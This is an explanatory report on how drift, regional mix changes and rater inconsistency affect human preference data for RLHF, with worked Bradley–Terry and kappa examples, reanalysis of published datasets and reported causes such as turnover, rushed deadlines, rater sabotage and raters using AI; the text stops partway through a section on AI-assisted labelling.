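# Detecting drift, regional bias and instability in the human preference data used to train AI models

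## What are preference data, and how can they drift?

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI model responses a person, called a rater, judged better. Each record holds the prompt, the responses, the choice and, ideally, some details about the rater. Raters may be paid contractors, crowdworkers or users who press a feedback button. Developers train chatbots, image generators and coding assistants on these records because nobody can write a formula for a helpful tone or a clear explanation, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

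RLHF ordinarily treats human preference as fixed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the assumption that, for a given prompt, one response has a set probability of being preferred to another, and each recorded choice is a noisy sample of that probability. Under this assumption, the noise averages out with enough samples. Drift is a change over time in the distribution that produces the preference data. It undermines the assumption because choices made in March and September may come from different distributions.

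### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose someone pastes a job application letter into a chatbot and asks whether it is ready to send. The model writes two responses. One tells the applicant that the letter is not ready and lists its faults. The other praises the letter and gently suggests a few changes. A rater reads both and picks the blunter one.

Many interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer a response, as well as which one they prefer. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces the rater to lean one way. Developers usually reduce these ratings to a preferred response and a rejected one before training. The preferred response was only judged better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong.

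The developer then uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. Next, the main model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the main model close to its starting point, normally a version the developer has already trained on example answers. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the main model directly on the recorded choices, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Drift is still a problem with DPO because, as *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out, both DPO and RLHF assume that preferences stay stable.

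After a model is deployed, users react to it, and their reactions can become the next round of data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools, trains its coding model Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' behaviour into reward signals, updates the model, tests it and deploys the result. The company says the whole cycle takes about five hours. Buying judgements from a data vendor is slower. Lambert gives the example of a contract worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, in which the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

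Developers keep collecting new data partly because old comparisons become less useful. Models phrase their responses differently, and feedback on responses from the current model, or a closely related one, trains it better than feedback on another model's responses. Such data is called "on-policy". In a project that collects on-policy data, the responses that raters see therefore change with every model update.

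### Who supplies the feedback

Paid workers still supply some of the judgements behind leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Such workers normally follow written instructions. According to Lambert, these can be intricate documents, with many corner cases and priorities, that the buyer and vendor agree on before collection starts.

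Users receive no instructions for giving feedback, and most give none at all. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes training with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of the model's messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, in which they raised the share of messages with a Love reaction to 10%, and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave Love reactions the most weight drew 28% more of them than the baseline did. A very sparse signal can therefore substantially change a deployed model's behavior. The signal is also uneven, because the reactions cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

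A developer can also ask another AI model to choose between the responses, or use a program when the answer can be checked, as in mathematics. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. An AI judge does not get tired, but replacing it with a newer version may change every later judgement at once.

### How choices become scores

Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores of two responses into the probability that a rater picks the first. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt, then

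P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives the blunt reply about the application letter a score of 1.2 and the gentle reply a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that raters will pick the blunt reply 69% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 2 would give 88%. Adding five points to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

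Training uses the formula to work out scores from recorded choices. For each choice, the training algorithm computes a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. The loss is 0.37 if the rater picked the blunt reply and 1.17 if the rater picked the gentle one. The algorithm then adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. If raters pick A over B in 68 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 68/32, or 0.75.

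The formula has no term for the person who made the choice. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, lists what the single number has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, but also the rater's psychology and culture and the interface. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judgement but is not given to the reward model. The rater's identity is an example, and so is the date if people judge differently in different months.

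Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. The majority gains slightly, while the students who needed the grant lose a great deal. The scores don't record this difference, because a choice shows which response a person preferred but not how much it mattered to them.

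Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and evenly drawn pairs, the merged score from Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the alternatives, taken over the whole mixed population of raters. The ranking therefore depends on which raters and responses are included, which the developer decides, often without meaning to. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) similarly notes that a single Bradley–Terry reward can fit badly when raters differ, and proposes logging how long each choice takes as an extra signal.

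### Four ways the data can change

Write x for the prompt, y for the pair of responses, a for the rater, c for the choice and t for the time of collection. The probability of any given record is then a product of four factors:

P_t(x, y, a, c) = P_t(x) × P_t(y | x) × P_t(a | x, y) × P_t(c | x, y, a)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor describes which prompts arrive, the second which responses the models write, the third who rates them, and the last what that person chooses. If the developer assigns comparisons to raters at random, the third factor simplifies to P_t(a). It doesn't simplify for user feedback, because the people who ask about mortgages also rate the answers. Drift means that at least one factor depends on t.

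**Prompt shift** is drift in what users or raters ask. If a chatbot used mainly for companionship becomes popular with accountants, the rate of Love reactions will probably fall, even if its answers are as good as before and each kind of user reacts the same way.

**Response shift** is drift in the responses being compared, usually because a new version of the model writes them. It can also change an old response's score when that score is a Borda count, which is the response's average win rate against the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. While the data contain only X and Y, X wins 60% of the time and scores higher. Then a new model version adds Z. X wins 60% of its comparisons with each opponent, so its average stays at 60%. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, which averages 70%. Y now scores higher than X,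 although no rater has changed their view of either.

**Composition shift** is drift in who the raters are, while each group's judgements stay the same. A vendor can cause it in a week by moving work from one country to another, and so can a redesign that makes the feedback button easier to find on a phone.

**Judgement shift** is drift in how the same kind of rater judges the same comparison. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, model it by making the Bradley–Terry score depend on time, so that r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, t), where y is now a single response. They warn that an algorithm that ignores time will treat real changes in preference as random error in the labels and give old choices the same weight as new ones. They list several causes of change, including new information, social influence and a change in the demographics of the people asked. In this report,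 that last cause counts as composition shift, and a time-dependent score does not separate it from the others. Their experiments also use simulated drift, which in some cases they produce by switching the reward model that supplies the labels. The results show how a method copes with drift, but do not measure how much drift real projects contain.

Judgement shift can occur without a change of opinion. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that long stretches of distressing or stressful work may alter what raters reward, but they have no new data from raters to test this. They also make a statistical point that holds even if the hypothesis is wrong. Effects that strike raters independently and in no consistent direction average out as the dataset grows, but a persistent push in one direction does not.

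### When the rater mix changes

Composition shift deserves a worked example, because it can look exactly like a change of mind. Suppose a company collects many comparisons between a blunter and a gentler answer. Raters in region A prefer the blunter answer 80% of the time, and raters in region B 40% of the time. At first, 70% of the judgements come from region A and 30% from region B. The overall preference for bluntness is

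0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 40% = 68%

The vendor then hires more people in region B, and the mix moves to 40% from A and 60% from B:

0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 40% = 56%

The figure has dropped by twelve points even though nobody has changed their mind. The reward model can't distinguish this from a real change of opinion. It would score the blunter answer 0.75 higher than the gentler one if trained on the first batch, but only 0.24 higher if trained on the second. If region A's share fell below a quarter, the overall preference for the blunter answer would drop below 50%, the score gap would change sign, and further training would push the main model towards gentler answers.

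An analyst who sees only the fall from 68% to 56% cannot tell what caused it. The overall figure depends on three unknowns, the regional mix and the preference in each of the two regions, and many combinations of them give the same result.

| What happened | Judgements from region A | A prefers blunter | B prefers blunter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 80% | 40% | 68% |
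| Only the mix changed | 40% | 80% | 40% | 56% |
| Only region A's judgements changed | 70% | 63% | 40% | 56% |
| Both regions' judgements changed | 70% | 68% | 28% | 56% |
| Mix and judgements both changed | 40% | 92% | 52% | 68% |

In the last row, both regions have moved twelve points towards bluntness, but the regional mix has shifted the other way, leaving the overall figure unchanged. Anyone monitoring only that figure would miss both changes.

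Prompt shift and response shift could also explain the fall. If regions A and B are replaced with technical and personal questions, the same arithmetic produces the same fall from a change in what people ask. Alternatively, the new model version's blunt answers may be ruder than the old version's.

Comparisons between whole datasets also run into this difficulty. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind. In one case, they trained a larger model on a smaller model's labels for HelpSteer3, a public dataset. The larger model beat the smaller one by 0.33 percentage points on HelpSteer3's test questions but fell 2.61 points short of it on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The two datasets may differ in prompts, response styles, annotation procedures and preference policies all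 at once, so the result doesn't show which difference kept the gain from carrying over.

Separating the causes requires more detailed records. If the company can split its data into slices (subsets, such as one region or language, that it monitors separately), it can easily tell the second row of the table from the third. To rule out changes in prompts and responses, it can also show raters anchor items, which are fixed comparisons repeated over time. The company needs statistical tests to judge how large a difference counts as a change. Records often lack the detail needed to separate the causes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that in the datasets outsiders can analyse, timestamps are often available, but rater identifiers are unreliable, and workload, breaks and earlier assignments are usually missing.

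Even when the data are sliced well, an apparent judgement shift inside region A may be a composition shift in a trait that nobody recorded. For example, the vendor may have begun to hire younger people there. Where the developer draws the line between the two kinds of shift therefore depends on what it knows about its raters.

### Regional bias and instability

Regional bias is a systematic gap between the preferences that a dataset records, or a model learns, and those of people in a region whom the developer wants the model to serve. It can exist without any change over time. In the example, the preference for bluntness is 68% in the starting data, while the true figure in region B is 40%, and this 28-point gap would persist if the mix didn't change. The change in the mix narrows region B's gap to 16 points but doubles region A's from 12 points to 24. Drift is therefore not always harmful,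 and whether this shift is welcome depends on where the model's users live.

Instability is variation in a judgement or a reward score when nothing relevant to response quality has changed. A rater who sees the same two replies on Tuesday and on Friday may pick a different one each time, and a reward model may change its score because someone added a blank line. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some recorded choices express no settled preference. The percentages above cannot show whether individual raters' choices are stable. Region A's 80% could describe a population in which 80% of people always choose the blunter answer, or one in which everyone chooses it 80% of the time. With one judgement per person, both populations produce the same data, so distinguishing them requires repeat judgements from the same raters.

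## How consistent are raters with themselves and each other?

Suppose region A's preference for the blunter answer drops from 80% to 74% within a month. To judge whether the drop means anything, the company has to know how much raters' choices vary when nothing has changed. Two measurements describe this variation. Agreement between raters is the share of comparisons on which two people, working separately, pick the same response. Self-agreement is the share on which one person picks the same response when shown the comparison again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue that researchers who measure agreement between raters should also measure self-agreement, because it shows whether the labels are stable.

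Self-agreement can also show whether region A's 80% comes from people with fixed views or from people who waver. People with fixed views would always repeat their choice, while people who each pick one option 80% of the time and the other 20% would repeat theirs only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two different people would agree 68% of the time either way, so comparing raters with each other can't distinguish these cases.

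Low agreement between raters is not always a fault. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists genuine disagreement, subjectivity and multiple plausible answers among its causes. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) gives the example of favourite ice cream flavours, where nobody expects raters to agree. We would still expect most people to give the same answer as before if asked again a week later.

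### Cohen's kappa

Two raters will agree on some comparisons by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of comparisons on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share we would expect if each rater chose independently at their own usual rate. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The table shows two raters who judge 100 comparisons in March and another 100 of the same kind in September.

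| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick the blunter answer | 55 | 20 |
| Only rater 1 picks the blunter answer | 15 | 10 |
| Only rater 2 picks the blunter answer | 10 | 15 |
| Both pick the gentler answer | 20 | 55 |
| Observed agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.43 |

In March, rater 1 picks the blunter answer 70% of the time and rater 2 picks it 65% of the time. By chance, they would both pick it in 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% of comparisons and both reject it in 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5%, so the expected chance agreement, p_e, is 56%. Their observed agreement is 75%, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.43.

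By September both raters have switched to preferring gentler answers. Rater 1 now picks the blunter answer 30% of the time and rater 2 picks it 35% of the time, but agreement and kappa are the same as in March. A reward model trained on the September data would learn the opposite preference from one trained on the March data, and a quality check based on agreement would not detect the change.

Kappa can also be very low when raters agree almost completely. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use what they remember about a person's preferences, two raters checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because raters with those acceptance rates would agree 99.5% of the time by chance. A fall in kappa may therefore only mean that the comparisons have become more one-sided. Developers can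 avoid much of this problem in preference data by randomizing which response appears on the left and recording each choice as "left" or "right". Each side then wins about half the time, which keeps p_e near 50%.

### What agreement can miss

Testing a reward model on held-out data, meaning choices the developer kept out of training, doesn't solve the problem in the September column. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the same affected raters supplied both the training and held-out choices, the two sets contain the same shift and the model will appear accurate.

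Comparing random halves of a dataset can't reveal a shift in preferences common to all raters, because it would appear in both halves. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), which measures how people judge advertising in chatbot responses, researchers repeatedly divided the human choices into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each. The halves matched closely, with a reliability of 0.975 when the adverts carried a label and 0.966 when they didn't. This is good evidence that there were enough choices for a stable average, but no evidence that the average would be the same six months later. Splitting the choices by date could reveal a shift, provided the prompts and responses were comparable.

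Agreement can also change because the group of raters changes, even if no individual's judgement does. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), raters marked whether texts contained stigma, and they agreed 66% of the time over all rounds. When a new rater joined in the third round, agreement fell to 39%. The two returning raters agreed with the newcomer little more often than chance would predict, which points to a composition shift. Training can raise agreement. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a project on posts from Myanmar, average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. Because the raters converged on a standard over time, labels from the first and fourth rounds may reflect different standards.

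### The same comparison, days later

A test–retest study measures self-agreement by showing people the same item twice, with a gap between.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest of preferences between chatbot responses. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. We would expect the same rate from people who had an 80% chance of choosing one response and a 20% chance of choosing the other each time they judged a comparison. The other 32% may not all be reversals, because the five-point scale also let participants rate the responses as about the same.

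Participants who had first called a response "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their reward model only on the strong preferences. This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is weak. The gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance, and ten people are too few to represent raters in general.

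*Moral Change or Noise?* reports on 404 people who chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed at least three sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Every session included the same six comparisons twice, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. On average, participants departed from their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other.

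These percentages measure how often people depart from their usual choice, whereas the 32% for chatbot responses measures how often the same person gives different answers on two occasions. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Someone who departs from it 6% of the time will do so 11% of the time. The hardest kidney decisions were therefore about as unstable as the chatbot comparisons.

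Repeating questions within a session helps separate momentary wavering from lasting change. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier kidney study with up to ten sessions, also did this in one of its two experiments. People who contradict themselves within one sitting have probably not changed their values, but drift is a better explanation if contradictions become more common as the gap between repeats grows. In the larger study, the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed. Agreement fell only slightly as the sessions got further apart (a rank correlation of −0.12). Some participants also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others kept changing how much weight they gave to each fact. Part of the instability therefore had a pattern, but the researchers could not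 tell from the choices alone whether reflection or fatigue caused it.

Raters are more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one. This is a lenient test, though, because one point on a five-point preference scale separates "slightly better" from "about the same".

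### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. They paired two prompts judged by the same rater if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody judged an identical prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within raters.

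By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rater's inconsistency rate was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is routine for typical raters.

The PRISM figures don't support such a broad conclusion. The pairing rule compares prompts, but the raters scored responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses, and only 44 of those 65 had responses from the same model. In the 71 pairs with different responses, more than half the total, the rater may simply have liked one response better than the other.

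The overall rate is also unclear. In a robustness check with the same 0.9 threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM are inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from the 19.9%, and the median of 56.4% is closer to the higher rate. In the same check, raising the similarity threshold from 0.6 to 1.0 left the rate almost unchanged, at between 54% and 55%. If differences between prompts had caused the score gaps, stricter matching should have reduced them. The scores may depend mainly on the responses, which the threshold doesn't take into account, but careless scoring could also explain the flat rate.

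The 44 exact repeats are better evidence. Their scores differ by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference, and 14 as preferences the rater made up on the spot. These labels are interpretations, and the researchers assumed from the start that greetings give people nothing to prefer. They also selected only repeats with large differences, so the 44 cases show that severe instability exists but not how common it is.

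The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three of these pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, one prompt should score higher, for example because it asks for a more graphic account of animal abuse, so a gap of more than 15 points can be correct. On the three equivalent pairs, 29.2% of score gaps exceeded 15 points and 16.7% exceeded 30. These are fairer estimates than the headline 35.7%, although they rest on only three pairs.

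Two of those pairs show why the change in the average matters as well as the individual gaps. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of scores differed by more than 30 points, but the average harm score only rose from 48.2 to 49.3 because the individual differences cancelled out. For two requests to disable safety systems in a nuclear reactor, 24% of scores differed by more than 30 points, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. The change in wording lowered scores overall, so a larger sample would not have removed the effect.

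The researchers also found that less consistent raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, and that removing these raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency by how widely a rater's scores varied within a topic, relative to random sets of that rater's scores. A careful rater who draws sharp distinctions within a topic could therefore look inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that whether removing such raters would improve a reward model is an open question.

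Neither dataset was built to measure self-agreement, and a rater's scores can change without changing their choices. For example, a rater who scores everything 15 points higher on Friday still ranks the responses in the same order. For new projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate for one person. If a rater's true self-agreement is 80%, the measured rate will often fall anywhere from 70% to 90%. Pooling these repeats across hundreds of raters would give a precise baseline.

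### Could stress move many raters at once?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stress shifts many raters' preferences in the same direction. They use "rater state" to mean a person's mood, attention and emotional regulation while judging. They suggest that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation and delay practical advice. The strain might come from ranking responses to prompts about abuse or suicide, or from content moderation, if a vendor moves people between moderation and preference ranking.

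Their argument about averaging takes one line of algebra. Let p be the normal probability that a rater picks the gentler answer, δ the change in that probability under strain, and f the share of judgements that raters make under strain. The overall preference is then

p + f × δ

If p is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, raters pick the gentler answer 53% of the time. With 100 independent judgements, the standard error is five points, which is too large to reliably detect the three-point shift. With 10,000, the standard error falls to half a point, and the developer becomes more confident in an estimate near 53%, which is wrong.

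Shared working conditions make the estimate even less reliable. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but doesn't enlarge it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these values for illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters, and the public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation.

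The most direct test would use a vendor's records. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for validating responses should rise with cumulative exposure to distressing material. It should also rise within long sessions, and in many raters at once when the share of distressing prompts jumps. The auditor would have to control for topic, model version and changes in instructions. If choices then stayed stable, the hypothesis would be weaker.

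Because outsiders rarely have such records, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also designed an audit of finished models. It uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety cases. The auditor collects at least five responses per prompt from each model and measures features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings and the ratio of validating sentences to sentences that redirect the user to advice or help. If strained raters shaped a model, these features should be strongest on the distressing prompts and near normal on the neutral ones, whereas a general training push towards warmth should raise them across all four groups.

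The paper is a proposal and reports no results from this audit. Its planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, to find out whether the measurements are reliable and can distinguish the stages. Even if the predicted pattern appeared, the pilot could not show that stress affected human raters, because another AI model, GPT-4o, rated the new comparisons used in Tulu's preference training.

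## What makes human feedback change during a project?

Suppose preference for the blunter answer in region A fell from 80% to 74%, and the company decides that this is too large a fall to be chance. The prompts and responses are comparable with the previous month's, so the cause probably lies with the raters. Each change in the table would produce exactly this fall on its own.

| Cause | Example | Kind of shift |
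|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Newcomers, who pick the blunter answer 60% of the time, now supply 30% of judgements | Composition |
| Revised instructions | A new rule rewards tact, and every rater becomes slightly less likely to pick the blunter answer | Judgement |
| Haste or carelessness | 20% of judgements become coin flips | Judgement |
| Sabotage | Raters deliberately reverse their real preference in 10% of judgements | Judgement |
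| AI use | 15% of judgements come from an AI model that picks the blunter answer 40% of the time | Composition |

The percentages in the table are invented, but journalists and researchers have reported every cause it lists. AI use counts as a composition shift because a rater who lets an AI choose has in effect been replaced by another rater. But the developer's records still show the human's name, so the change will look like a judgement shift until someone discovers that the rater used AI.

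### Turnover and reassignment

A vendor can lose part of its workforce within weeks. In August 2025, more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products, including Gemini, lost their jobs in at least two rounds of layoffs, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*. They worked as "super raters" for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and many reportedly held master's degrees or doctorates. If people with less training took over their tasks, that would be a composition shift, probably largest on technical prompts. Only a comparison of ratings from before and after the layoffs could show whether this happened.

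Hiring can also change the mix of raters. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Such a workforce probably changes with the job market, even if the vendor's hiring rules stay the same. The article also describes a rater whose allotted time per task fell sharply while the workforce tripled. The newcomers could cause a composition shift while the tighter deadline causes a judgement shift among existing raters, and a monthly average would combine the two. Comparing only the raters who worked both before and after these changes would remove the newcomers' effect.

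The mix of raters judging a subject can change even when nobody joins or leaves the workforce. GlobalLogic's raters could once skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google reportedly told the firm to end this practice in December 2024. Raters then had to judge the parts they understood and note what they didn't know. Under such a rule, specialists would supply a smaller share of the judgements on medical or legal prompts, even with the same workforce. Counting raters by qualification within each subject would reveal this change, which a count across the whole workforce would miss.

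Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms. If so, the new rule may have distorted Google's measurements of Gemini but not its training data.

### New instructions and shorter deadlines

Developers also change raters' judgements on purpose by rewriting their instructions. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations to improve the chatbot's replies. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor summarises what the user wanted, then critiques several replies and rates them from one to seven. The project aims to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and its language more restrained, with fewer emojis.

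The instructions also forbid replies claiming personal experience. ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like", according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which summarises the investigation. One reviewer told 404 Media that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. This single account doesn't establish how often the rules changed or how much the ratings changed.

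When the instructions to raters change partway through a project, the combined data can match neither version. Suppose replies that claim personal experience win 70% of 6,000 comparisons before a rule forbids them, and 20% of 4,000 comparisons afterwards. They win 50% overall, so a reward model trained without the dates would score them the same as competing replies, even though every rater followed the rules in force at the time. The developer can separate the two periods if it stores the version of the instructions with each judgement.

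When instructions contradict each other, some raters will follow one rule and some the other, which lowers agreement between them. If a supervisor then settles the question in a chat channel, the average rating may shift even though the written guidelines did not change, which makes the shift harder to trace.

Shorter deadlines can change judgements even when the instructions stay the same. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that contractors reviewing answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had only three minutes per response. That is enough time to notice a confident tone or a tidy layout, but often too little to check a claim about a drug dose. Hurried raters will probably give more weight to what they can see at a glance, especially when answers are long or technical. Prolonged strain could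 also change their choices, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect.

### Careless and hostile rating

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and admitted to sabotaging the ratings, either by paying no attention and choosing at random or by deliberately picking the worst response. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

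The arithmetic partly supports them. Let p be the share of careful judgements that favour the blunter answer. If a share f of all judgements are coin flips, the recorded preference becomes

p + f × (0.5 − p)

If raters instead reverse their real preference in a share g of judgements, it becomes

p + g × (1 − 2p)

Coin flips in a share f of judgements and reversals in a share g produce the same totals whenever g is half of f. For example, coin flips in 20% of judgements have the same effect as reversals in 10%. Both move preferences towards 50%, so region A's 80% falls to 74% and region B's 40% rises to 42%. A new rule in favour of tact would probably lower both figures, which gives the company one way to distinguish this rule from carelessness or sabotage.

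In region A, the gap between the two reward scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but the blunter answer keeps the higher score unless raters reverse at least half of their choices. One saboteur among hundreds of raters will therefore barely affect the model, but the danger is greater where there are few raters. If one of the five raters for a less common language always reverses their choices, an 80% preference in that language becomes 68%.

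Individual annotators' records can help distinguish carelessness from sabotage. An annotator who answers at random will agree with colleagues on about half of all two-way comparisons, while a consistent saboteur will agree on fewer than half of those where the colleagues share a clear preference.

### Raters who let an AI answer

Most of Cox's second article concerns contractors who use AI to do their rating. Three people who work on OpenAI projects told Cox that reviewers must not use AI, and two of them said that people had lost their jobs for it. One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

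One source claimed that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Anonymous testimony like this, and like the saboteur's, shows that these things happen, but not how often or what share of judgements came from an AI. It also leaves out everyone who was never caught. The dismissals also cause turnover, so enforcing the rule can produce another composition shift.

An internal document that Cox obtained tells the people who check contractors' work not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because such tools "are not reliable". They are told to judge the overall pattern, and not to tell suspects what gave them away, since this would make AI use easier to hide. Checkers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. The first two signs only help when raters write something, such as the summaries and critiques in Project Lily. When raters just click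 on the left or right response, checkers can only examine the choice and how long it took.

Academic researchers have similar difficulties. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowdworkers, 44 reported AI-generated responses in their data. The share of responses affected could be much lower or higher than 44%, which is the share of researchers who noticed the practice. The rate was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, who may be better at spotting AI use but have probably also run more studies in which to encounter it.

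Of the 44 researchers, 28 cited an AI-like writing style as a sign of AI-generated responses, and 28 cited unusually fast completion. Only five used automated detectors. Most had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, usually warnings or attention checks. Anyone whose precautions worked perfectly would not be among the 44, so this doesn't prove that precautions are useless. Twenty-five researchers excluded the AI-generated responses they found, while six included them without special treatment. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

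### What AI suggestions do to the labels

To measure how AI answers change a dataset, researchers need to know what people would have chosen without them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment, recording their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations. The main task used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and Covid vaccination. Participants chose which of 20 themes applied to each excerpt, and five people labelled each one in each condition.

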